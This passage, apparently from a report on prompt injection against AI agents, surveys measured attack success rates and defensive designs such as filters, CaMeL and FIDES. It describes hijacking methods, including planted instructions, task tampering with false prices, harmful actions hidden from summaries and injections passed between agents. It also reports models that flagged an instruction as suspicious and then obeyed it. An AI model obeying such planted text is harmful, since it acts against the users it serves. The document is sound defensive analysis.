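Google also scanned Common Crawl and found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. As Khodayari and colleagues point out, Google did not estimate how common such instructions were on the web as a whole. A 32% rise from a very low base would matter little to most users, and three months is a short time to judge a trend.

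### What a keyword search misses

A keyword search finds only wording already on its list, so it can miss instructions in other languages, in images or in unfamiliar phrasing. A public archive also leaves out inboxes, private documents and most pages that require a login, where Brackwell's assistant does much of its reading. A site could also show AI agents a different page from the one it shows the archive. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their count as a lower bound.

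The method also affects which attacks the collection contains. In 99% of the confirmed cases, the text contained an instruction to drop the current task and do something else. That isn't surprising, because the researchers built their list from known attacks, many of which work this way. A subtle request to think well of a particular supplier would have been less likely to match, and a false price list would not have matched because it contains no instruction.

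### How often models obeyed what was on the web

Khodayari and colleagues used 100 of these instructions in the summarising test mentioned earlier in connection with CVs. They gave each page to 13 models in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models obeyed the planted instruction in 81 runs, about 1.6%.

The rate depended on the format and the model. The peak of 8% came from small models reading plain text, where the average across all models was 3.9%. With the page's structure preserved, the average was between 0.2% and 1.1%. The 0.2% figure, for raw pages, exaggerates the benefit of structure because about a quarter of those runs ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model's context. Compact snapshots of the page as a browser displays it give a fairer comparison. Only 3.5% of those runs failed, and models obeyed 1.1% of the time, so structure seems to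 help.

In six runs, the model warned that the page contained a suspicious instruction and then followed it anyway. This fits the laboratory finding that a model can recognise an attack and still comply.

### A public competition

The instructions on the web were mostly crude and rarely tuned to a particular model. People trying to win money do better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. For a share of $40,000, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

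The overall success rate was 3.2%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer.

The 41 scenarios covered office tools, programming and operating a computer through its screen. An attack succeeded only if the agent took a specific harmful action and, in most scenarios, did not reveal it in its final reply. In one scenario, the attacker had to get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A user who read only that summary would have had no reason to check the inbox.

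Participants had advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. They could read the conversation so far, knew which action to aim for and saw how the agent responded. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable these agents are within a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. However, some features of the competition lowered the success rates. An attack that did its damage but left a visible clue usually counted as a failure, and a beginner's attempt counted as much as an expert's.

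The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants asked the judges to score only 67,634 of their attempts, presumably the promising ones, and the same 8,648 successes are 12.8% of those.

### Longer tasks and different software

A more recent benchmark, *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), found higher rates. It gave 19 models long computing jobs, such as repairing a program or setting up a server, and planted instructions in files and program output the models would come across. On average, 19.6% of the attacks worked.

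Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite followed the highest share of attacks, 41.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but this doesn't show that the model was robust, because many of its runs hit a spending limit and stopped early. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano had the next lowest rate, 8.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5 followed 26.3% of the attacks while completing the user's task in 94% of the attacked runs. It often carried out the planted instruction as one more step in the job, so a user who checked only whether the job was done would have been satisfied.

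These rates also depend on how the researchers detected successful attacks. A language model acting as judge put the success rate against GPT-5.4 at 12.6%, whereas an automatic check for concrete traces, such as altered files, put it at 19.6%. People who reviewed a sample of runs found that the judge tended to miss successful attacks.

The software around the model made a large difference to how often attacks worked. Nguyen and colleagues first ran every model in a simple agent program that does everything through typed commands. They then took 456 cases in which an attack had worked and replayed them in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two commercial programming agents, where only 22% worked again. Some of the drop may be chance, since an attack that worked once might also fail when repeated in the original program. Even so, a company can't assume that a success rate measured in one product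 applies to another.

Attack success rates also vary between models running in the same software. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of one fixed attack message on 11 models with publicly available weights, including the company's own model, Beam. Across the models and two sets of tasks, the attack succeeded between 0% and 45.4% of the time. A low rate does not necessarily show that a model resists attacks. Nemotron 3 Ultra seldom fell for this one partly because it often made little progress on its tasks.

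### Why a low rate can still matter

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, the lowest in the competition, an attacker has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a more than 99% chance in 1,000.

But real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark that used very strong attacks and allowed repeated tries.

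| Attempts | Measured success against Opus 4.5 | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The gap at 100 attempts probably arises because some situations are much harder to attack than others. In an extreme case where an attack always worked on 5 tasks out of 100 and never on the rest, the success rate would be 5% after one attempt and still 5% after a thousand. The Opus 4.5 results fall between this extreme and fully independent attempts, since repeated attempts raised the success rate a great deal but did not succeed in every situation.

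Dependence can also help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure will make better attempts later, and participants in the competition could adapt attacks that had worked on one model for use on another. If Brackwell and fifty other manufacturers use the same model, an email that works against one assistant may work against many of them on the same day. Each company would see a low average success rate, but far more attacks would succeed in one particular week.

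The attack success rate for Opus 4.5 also depended heavily on the attackers. It was 0.5% in the competition and 4.7% for a single attempt in the benchmark. The rates differ because the competition counted every participant's experiments, while the benchmark used attacks that its designers considered very strong.

Reflection separates the success rate per attempt from the share of scenarios in which any attempt works. Beam obeyed the fixed message in only 3.1% and 3.6% of cases on the two sets of tasks. Gray Swan then tested Beam with an automated attacker that could try up to 200 times in each scenario. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but at least one worked in most scenarios, so Beam can be accurately described as resistant or breakable depending on which result is quoted.

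### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish some of their results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that an attack's success depends heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat, 200 attempts against the model in a restricted programming environment all failed. When the model worked through a graphical interface and reasoned at length, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards.

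Three months later, the card for Opus 4.8 reported on agents that use a web browser. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded without safeguards, down from 50.7% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. Safeguards added to the model reduced the rate to 0.5%, so they provided most of the protection. A company that builds its own assistant on the same model may not get them automatically, so Brackwell should ask whether the 31.5% or the 0.5% rate applies to its product.

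The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on browser agents using the next model, Opus 5, succeeded across 129 test scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later Anthropic card, says that robustness to indirect prompt injection improved again.

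Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a very good result, but the true success rate may be above zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, this attacker might be able to succeed in as many as 2.3% of those situations, since at that rate a sample of 129 would contain no successes about one time in twenty. The scenarios weren't a random sample, because Anthropic chose them. Anthropic also chose the attacker, and a different one might do better.

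Developers test different things, so their results are hard to compare. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covered only connectors, which link the model to outside services, and used attacks OpenAI already knew about. It reported a robustness score, where higher is better, instead of an attack success rate. A buyer would learn little about which model is safer by comparing that score with Anthropic's browser results.

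### Training, marking and filters

Developers try to lower these rates in several ways, and most products combine them.

One approach, mentioned earlier, trains a model to rank instructions by their source. OpenAI proposed it in 2024 as the "instruction hierarchy". The model practises on conversations in which instructions conflict. A related method, SecAlign, uses preference training. The model gets a task with a command planted in the data and two possible replies, one that does what the user asked and one that obeys the command. Training makes the first reply more likely relative to the second. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate marked fields and trains the model to follow only the instructions in the instruction field. All three methods still rely on the model to decide which instructions to follow.

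A simpler approach is to mark untrusted text when the software builds the context. Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting, in which the software adds markers to outside text or changes its encoding, and the system prompt explains what the marks mean. Developers can also warn the model not to obey instructions in documents or tool results, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model reads it last.

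Filters work separately from the main model. They read incoming text and block or remove anything that looks like an attack. Some are small classifiers trained on examples of attacks and ordinary text, while others are language models told to look for manipulation.

Nguyen and colleagues compared several defences on the tasks where agents had been most vulnerable. Without a defence, 58.2% of attacks on these tasks succeeded. An explicit warning reduced that to 14.3%, and marking the source of each piece of text reduced it to about 26%. Rewording incoming text was less reliable and made two of the five models easier to attack. Two well-known filters, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, reduced the rate only to about 44%. Their developers designed them to catch harmful conversations, which commands in configuration files don't resemble.

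A few sentences of warning did better than dedicated filters, and Reflection found something similar. A short policy in the developer's instructions cut the success rate of its fixed attack from 43.4% to 1.1% for the most vulnerable model on one set of tasks, and from 3.1% to 0.3% for Beam. But the wording of these attacks was fixed and took no account of the warning, so the results are weak evidence of how well a warning would work against an attacker who expects one.

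Defences can also make an agent less useful. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the warning lowered the share of tasks that Gemma 3 12B completed by 16.9 percentage points. It raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's share by 42.4 points, perhaps because the model stopped abandoning its work to follow the attacker's instructions. Because the effect varies between models, a company has to test a defence on the model it uses.

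### Attacks that spoil the user's own task

Most tests count an attack as successful when the agent does something unrelated to its task, such as sending a file to a stranger. But an attacker can also let the agent carry out its task and corrupt the result. For example, a supplier could get Brackwell's assistant to order the right hinges at the wrong price. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, researchers at Amazon measured this kind of attack, which they call task tampering.

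In one case, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The user has told it to follow the platform's order record, which allows a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence misstates the amount. If the agent refunds $1,074.99, it has completed the right task with the right tool but paid the wrong amount.

The benchmark has 90 such cases, set in an office, a software project and an online marketplace. Each case has several versions of the planted text, all aimed at the same harmful result. Some versions tell the agent what outcome to pursue. Others make a false claim, such as one about the current state of the dispute or what a recorded figure means. Many of them contain no command, like the forged test report in Brackwell's files, but they still count as injection because the benchmark defines it by authority rather than wording.

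Across five models, 17.0% of the attacks worked without a defence. The rates ranged from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1. False claims about the current state worked slightly more often (18.6%) than text that tried to change the agent's goal (15.0%).

The gap became much wider when the researchers added a filter that removes suspicious text. Attacks on the agent's goal then succeeded only 2.4% of the time, while false claims about the current state succeeded 12.1% of the time and false claims about the meaning of a figure 9.5%. In two models the researchers examined closely, the filter completely removed about 80% of the goal-changing texts and roughly 30% of these two kinds of false claim. The pattern persisted when they reworded the attacks to be harder to detect. A company that tested this filter only against commands would greatly overestimate its own safety.

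Checking which tools the agent may use helped even less. With one such system, 15.4% of the attacks succeeded, because an agent that settles disputes must be able to issue refunds. The system also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed from 95% to 75%.

Every request in the benchmark specifies which record or procedure settles the decision, which makes the agents' task easier, since real users seldom spell this out. But the researchers also paired each attack with a task it could affect, and a real attacker can't count on finding one. The five models are no longer the newest, so the gap between the rates for commands and false claims is probably more informative than the rates themselves.

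### Attackers who adapt

Most of the results so far come from attacks written before the attacker had seen the defence. An adaptive attacker knows or learns how the defence works and revises the attack after each failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so companies that depend on such defences took part in the testing.

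Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, two aimed mainly at jailbreaks and the rest at prompt injection. In the designers' first tests, most of these defences had kept attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used several automated methods, each of which proposes an attack, scores the result and improves the next proposal, and also held a competition with more than 500 participants. They overcame all 12 defences, in most cases with a success rate above 90%.

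The table shows these results beside those from the fixed tests. The studies used different models, tasks and filters, so the numbers are comparable only within a column. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Defence | Fixed attacks on vulnerable tasks (Nguyen and colleagues) | Task tampering (*Beyond Instruction Override*) | Adaptive attacks (Nasr and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 17.0% | – |
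| Warning the model | 14.3% | – | – |
| Marking outside text | about 26% | 15.6% | above 95% |
| Repeating the user's request | – | 10.4% | above 95% |
| Filters | about 44% | 6.6% | 71% to above 90% |
| Defensive training | – | – | 96% to 100% |

Defensive training shows the largest gap between the usual attacks and adaptive ones. On the standard AgentDojo tasks, 2% of the usual attacks succeeded against a model trained with a version of SecAlign, compared with 96% of adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues compare this to earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed collection of attacks taught models to resist little beyond that collection. In that work, training gave real protection only when it generated new attacks against the model as it learned, and only against attacks of the same general kind.

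People were better attackers than the automated methods. On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively found a successful attack in every scenario. A developer who tests a defence only with automated attacks may therefore overestimate how well it works.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, the filter's confidence score after each attempt. They tested whether a defence could be broken and did not measure how much effort it would take. A hinge supplier who sends one email and never sees the assistant's reply is in a much weaker position, so the results don't show that 95% of attacks on a company with spotlighting would succeed. The results do show that a low success rate for old attacks is no evidence that a defence will stop someone who studies it.

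These defences are still useful. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are easy to install and can stop unsophisticated attacks, and most of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were unsophisticated. A filter may therefore remove most of the attacks an assistant encounters today, though it may stop very few of those a determined competitor would send.

### Whether the remaining risk is manageable

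Developers can reasonably argue that a low rate of successful attacks is acceptable. Anthropic's published rates have fallen from one model to the next, and a product can combine a trained model, marked text and a filter, so that an attack must get past all three. Attackers outside a laboratory also mostly lack information about the system they are attacking, and repeated failures may alert someone. Companies already live with spam and invoice fraud without expecting to eliminate them. In December 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder noted, and continued to sell agents. This is consistent if the aim is to keep losses low enough that agents are still worth using.

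PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Anthropic had reduced an adaptive attacker's success rate to 1%, but that the company still considers the risk meaningful and the problem unsolved.

Critics can reply that the comparison with spam understates the risk. A person can delete the few unwanted messages that get past a spam filter with a 1% failure rate, but an agent that fails as often may send money before anyone can stop it. Also, if an assistant is safe in 99 situations out of 100, attackers will look for the other one, and the average success rate doesn't measure how often attacks work there. And if attacks become more profitable as agents gain access to more accounts, the number of attempts could rise faster than the success rate falls.

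Whether an attack success rate is acceptable depends mainly on what a successful attack could do. Brackwell could reasonably accept a 1% rate for an assistant that summarises brochures, since a buyer can check a summary against the original and a bad one does limited damage. It would be reckless to accept the same rate for an assistant that can change a supplier's bank details on its own. Brackwell could wait for a model with a lower rate, but it would still be relying on tests that someone else had designed. It can remove the danger of the model changing bank details today by not giving it that ability.

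## System designs that limit what untrusted text can affect

Taking away the assistant's ability to change bank details is a simple example of a wider approach, in which designers assume that planted text will sometimes deceive the model and use ordinary software to restrict what a deceived model can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets a strict aim that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

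### Biba's integrity levels

The idea is much older than language models. Military computer systems of the 1970s had rules to stop secrets from reaching people without clearance. In 1977 Kenneth Biba, a researcher at the MITRE Corporation, reversed those rules to stop unreliable information from reaching important records. In Biba's model, every program and every piece of data has an integrity level, I. The strict version has two main rules:

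a program may read data only if I(data) ≥ I(program)

a program may write data only if I(program) ≥ I(data)

Security engineers call these rules "no read down" and "no write up". Together they keep information from moving from a lower level to a higher one, even through a chain of programs.

Suppose Brackwell gives its ordering system a high level and supplier emails a low one. An assistant with a high level can't read the emails, and one with a low level can read them but can't write an order. The assistant's job is to turn quotations into orders, and it can't do that at either level.

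Biba also described a looser version, in which a program may read any data, but its own level falls to that of the least reliable data it has read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested a very similar rule at Microsoft on the AgentDojo tasks. The basic agent started out trusted but lost that status when untrusted text entered its context, and the software then blocked most consequential actions. A single email lowered the status of everything the agent did afterwards, including steps the user had explicitly requested. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no attacker present, the share of banking tasks the agent completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%, and of Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20.0%.

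### Giving the agent less to misuse

Least privilege, a long-standing security rule, means giving each program only the access its job requires. Brackwell's assistant has to draft orders and read the register of approved suppliers, so its account shouldn't be able to edit the register, make payments or raise the limit above which a manager must approve an order. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. If the assistant uses a buyer's account, it can do everything the buyer can, whether or not the task requires it.

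Least privilege can't remove an ability that the job needs. An assistant that drafts orders can still draft a wrong one, just as the refund agents in *Beyond Instruction Override* used the correct tool but paid wrong amounts.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three requires supervision, such as a person's approval. Brackwell's assistant has all three. It could satisfy the rule by reading only emails from trusted senders, one of Meta's suggestions for an email assistant, but those senders would include Brackwell's suppliers, which stand to gain from a slanted comparison. It would be better for a buyer, rather than the assistant, to send the orders.

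The rule is better suited to preventing theft than to protecting decisions. An agent that reads supplier emails and confidential prices but can't send anything complies with the rule, yet it may still recommend the wrong supplier. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address misinformation in an agent's response and considers this one of the less serious consequences of prompt injection, but Brackwell's assistant exists to make recommendations.

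A system can ask a person to confirm consequential actions, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe ones. Confirmation should work better if requests are rare, so some of the more elaborate designs are meant to reduce their number.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They propose building narrower agents and describe six ways to do so.

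| Pattern | How it works | What planted text in outside data can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing to the model's choice, since the model never reads it |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside text | Change what goes into an action, such as the body of an email |
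| Map-reduce | A separate, restricted model reads each document and returns something limited, such as a number | Change the result for its own document |
| Dual model | One model plans and calls tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | Change the values that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a complete program, and software runs it | Change the values that the program handles |
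| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message from the context once it has served its purpose | Affect the reply, because the pattern targets planted text in the user's message |

Map-reduce suits price comparisons. Brackwell could have a separate model read each quotation and return one number, then have an ordinary program find the lowest. Text in one supplier's email that told the model to mark down a rival would have no effect, because the model reading that email cannot change the rival's price.

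### How CaMeL works

Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, developed it into a full system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

Suppose a buyer asks Brackwell's assistant to collect quotations for 40,000 hinges and draft an order to the cheapest certified supplier. A planning model receives the request and a description of the available tools, but no emails. It writes a program, in a restricted form of Python, that searches the inbox, extracts a price from each quotation, looks up each supplier's certificate and drafts an order.

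When the program needs something from an email, it passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. That model returns a value in a set format, such as a price. The program stores the value in a variable and never passes it to the planning model. If the email contains an instruction to order from a particular firm, the quarantined model may follow it, but the most it can do is return a wrong price.

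Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and a value calculated from others inherits their sources. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, its inputs and their records, then allows or refuses the call.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why CaMeL needs both separate models and policies. Separating the models stops planted text from changing the plan, but an attacker may still corrupt the data that a correct step uses, such as the account number in a payment. The policies are meant to catch this kind of corruption.

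Protecting the plan is called control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as confining the agent to a program determined only by trusted information. Untrusted data can still affect which branch of the program runs. If the program orders from the cheaper of two firms, either firm's email can affect which one is chosen, but neither email can add a step that pays someone else.

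### How FIDES differs

Costa and colleagues' own system, FIDES, also stores untrusted text in variables and uses a quarantined model. But its planner chooses one step at a time instead of committing to a whole program at the start, and it can read any result that is safe to show it.

FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can list who may read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. FIDES hides a result from the planner only when showing it would lower the integrity of the context. The planner might see an email's date, for example, but only the name of a variable in place of the body. Unlike CaMeL's planner, it can open the variable if it has to, but the context then becomes untrusted and the software restricts what the agent may do next.

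FIDES can also label how much information a value could carry. Free text can carry a whole instruction, while a yes-or-no answer carries one bit. The planner can therefore use the quarantined model to check whether an email requests a meeting, and a policy may let the planner act on the answer. An attacker could cause a false "yes" but couldn't insert a command. Sometimes a false "yes" is enough for the attacker, though, such as when the question is whether a supplier has a valid certificate.

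### Labelling a hinge order

Costa and colleagues describe a more detailed integrity label, which lists everyone who could have written a value. When the software combines two values, it merges their lists:

label(x combined with y) = label(x) ∪ label(y)

Suppose Corley, the hinge maker that spread the rumour about Dunmore, emails a quotation of 30 cents a hinge. The email also says that Corley has a new bank account and that Brackwell no longer requires approval for orders under $20,000. The real limit is $10,000.

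| Value | Source | Label | Where the policy lets it go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity: 40,000 | The buyer's request | {buyer} | The order |
| Unit price: $0.30 | Corley's email | {Corley} | Corley's "quoted price" field, if it is a number |
| Order total: $12,000 | Quantity × unit price | {buyer, Corley} | The order, and the comparison with the approval limit |
| "New" bank account | Corley's email | {Corley} | A note to the accounts staff, but not the payee field |
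| Corley's registered account | The supplier register | {accounts staff} | The payee field |
| Approval limit: $10,000 | The finance policy | {finance managers} | The comparison with the order total |

The email supplies the price, but it can't supply the payee's account, because that field accepts only values labeled {accounts staff}. It can't change the approval limit either, because the plan has no step that edits the limit and the comparison accepts only a value from the finance managers. The total exceeds $10,000, so the software sends the order to a manager for approval, regardless of how the model interpreted Corley's claim.

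This policy checks who is entitled to set each value, which is more precise than checking whether the value is trusted. *CaMeLoT* gives an example rule that blocks any payment if untrusted data has affected the payee or the amount. Brackwell could hardly use it, because the amount on every invoice comes from a supplier. *Beyond Instruction Override* recommends accepting each consequential input only from a source authorised to set it. Under such a rule, Corley's original email about Dunmore's safety certificate would not have affected the order, because a competitor isn't entitled to fill in that field.

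Corley's email still has some influence over who gets paid. The account number comes from the register, but the program chooses between the registered suppliers by comparing their quoted prices. If the software tracked this indirect influence, every supplier that had quoted a price would appear in the payee's label, and the policy would block every order. FIDES therefore tracks only direct flows, in which data passes into a value, and ignores data that only affected which value was chosen. That is a sensible compromise for Brackwell, since prices are supposed to affect which supplier wins.

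### What the guarantee covers

With this policy in place, Brackwell could say that no text in a supplier's email can put an unregistered account into the payee field. This is a stronger claim than saying that attacks rarely succeed. Rewording the email wouldn't help an attacker, because the software that makes the check doesn't rely on a model's judgement. But the claim is true only under several conditions.

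These designs depend on the user's request being genuine. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES, but does not cover attacks through the user's request, the system prompt or the tool descriptions. Summary buttons that write a company's instruction into the user's own message would get past such a system, and so would an intruder who rewrote the system prompt.

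The labels also have to be right. For their tests, Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

Protection also depends heavily on the policy. With policies switched on, Costa and colleagues found no successful attacks on FIDES, compared with 152 on an unprotected agent. But their policy for sending money checked only whether the planner's context was trusted when it issued the payment. It did not check the labels on the account number and the amount, so Corley's "new" account could have reached the payee field without violating the policy. They describe a stricter policy that also checks the inputs, but did not apply it to payments in these tests. They also excluded attacks that only change what the agent writes, such as one that makes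 it recommend a particular destination.

The mathematical results vary in strength. Costa and colleagues work out their formal property in terms of secrecy, and it covers only direct flows. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a noninterference theorem for a formal model of agents. Under this stricter property, changing the untrusted input cannot change the protected output. The paper applies the theorem to a CaMeL-style planner, where an injected prompt can't change the subject or body of the message the planner sends. Theorems like this apply to a real product only if its software matches the formal model.

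A guarantee that holds for one agent may fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without data policies. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The instruction didn't change the first two agents' plans, but the coordinator included the summary in its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and added a step that emailed the data out.

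Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries the instruction, and the interpreter rejects it if any part came from a tool's output. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's planner can refer to but not read. They tested it on AgentDojo tasks divided among teams of agents, with 949 attacked cases for each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% may understate what an attacker could do by targeting the messages between agents, because the attacks came from a benchmark written for single agents.

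### Who writes the labels and policies

In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that developers label their own data sources and declare what each tool may accept. The software treats an unlabelled tool as trusted, so a forgotten label leaves a gap. Microsoft has asked for feedback on reversing that default. The change would better protect integrity, but developers would have to label more sources before their agents could do much.

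Microsoft and GitHub have also added experimental, opt-in support to Copilot CLI, a coding agent. GitHub's server can now supply the labels. According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, the server marks files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. That is a reasonable starting point, but an employee can copy a stranger's text into a private repository, much as Brackwell's buyer put Corley's rumour into an internal memo.

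Mistakes in a policy are easier to fix before an agent acts. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension to CaMeL translates the planner's program into a map of every path the program could take and checks the map against rules before any tool runs. For example, a rule might require a manager's approval before any order above the limit. If a path breaks the rule, the software shows that path to the planner, which can revise the program. A language model can help translate written rules into formal ones, but a mistranslation could make the software enforce the wrong rule.

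### A false price in a permitted field

Suppose Corley quotes 24 cents a hinge when it intends to charge 30. The policy allows the price because it is a number, comes from Corley and goes into Corley's price field. The quote undercuts Dunmore's honest 27 cents and lowers the order total to $9,600, which is below the approval limit. Corley therefore wins the order without a manager's review, even though every label is correct and every step follows the plan.

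*Beyond Instruction Override* notes that tracking where a value came from does not show that it is true. CaMeL still gave good protection when the researchers wrote strict policies requiring values such as recipients and amounts to come from trusted fields. Only 1.3% of attacks succeeded, and false claims, which had often got past the filter, succeeded no more often than commands. But the agents completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 95.3% without a defence. Brackwell also lacks the kind of trusted record that settled each case in the benchmark, because only Corley can set its price.

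Ordinary purchasing controls are more useful here. Brackwell can flag a quotation far below last year's price, make the order binding at the quoted price, and refuse to pay an invoice that exceeds it. None of these would expose the lie when Corley tells it, but the last two would make it unprofitable. These controls wouldn't help with the forged durability report, and Brackwell might discover that problem only when its cabinets started to fail.

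Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a related weakness, because what the screen shows determines which branch of the plan they follow. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested an advertising banner that imitated a cookie notice. The attack succeeded, and adding a check of the page's underlying structure stopped some types of banner but not others.

### The cost in usefulness

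Costa and colleagues also ran their tests with o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack. The middle column is for agents whose whole context is treated as untrusted once they read untrusted text.

| Tasks | No policy checks | Whole context loses trust | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
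| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

FIDES recovered much of what the cruder rule lost, except in travel, where the policies already allowed many tools to run in an untrusted context. Many of the remaining failures were intended. Some banking tasks, for example, required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is designed to prevent. A person might want this, but the software can't distinguish a genuine bill from a planted one.

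Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary widely. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a smaller reduction on a different benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by less than one further point for those two.

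Part of the difference comes from the policies. *Beyond Instruction Override* enforced strict ones, whereas Peters-Gill and colleagues set none and so measured only what is lost by fixing the plan in advance. Documentation also matters, because CaMeL's planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of that output. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore first added a description of each tool's output format.

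Designers usually reply that better models will reduce the loss in task performance. There is some evidence for this, since the strongest models lost least in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, and FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks with o1 compared with 41% with GPT-4o. But a better planner can't complete a task that the policy forbids. The designs also use more computing. In the computer-use study, CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, while a version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it resent the full history to the planner at every step.

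Kolluri and colleagues accept that designs like these can lower task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, but they object that the figure comes from comparing a protected agent working alone with an unprotected agent that may act freely. In practice, many products ask a person to approve every consequential action. When the researchers allowed no approvals, an agent that needed approval for each consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks with OpenAI's o3-mini. FIDES completed 50.1%, and PRUDENTIA, whose planner knows the labels and policies, completed 59.1%.

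PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user answers one question instead of ten. However, if the user overlooks an eleventh item added by an attacker, the agent will treat that item as trusted too. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would catch malicious requests, and left the design of the approval screen to future work.

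Their argument is strongest for companies that already require approval for everything. If Brackwell's buyers confirm every order today, a labelling system would let them concentrate on the few that break a rule. A company that lets its agent act without approval would notice only the lost tasks, at least until an attack succeeded.

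## Access control, provenance and recovery for the text an AI relies on

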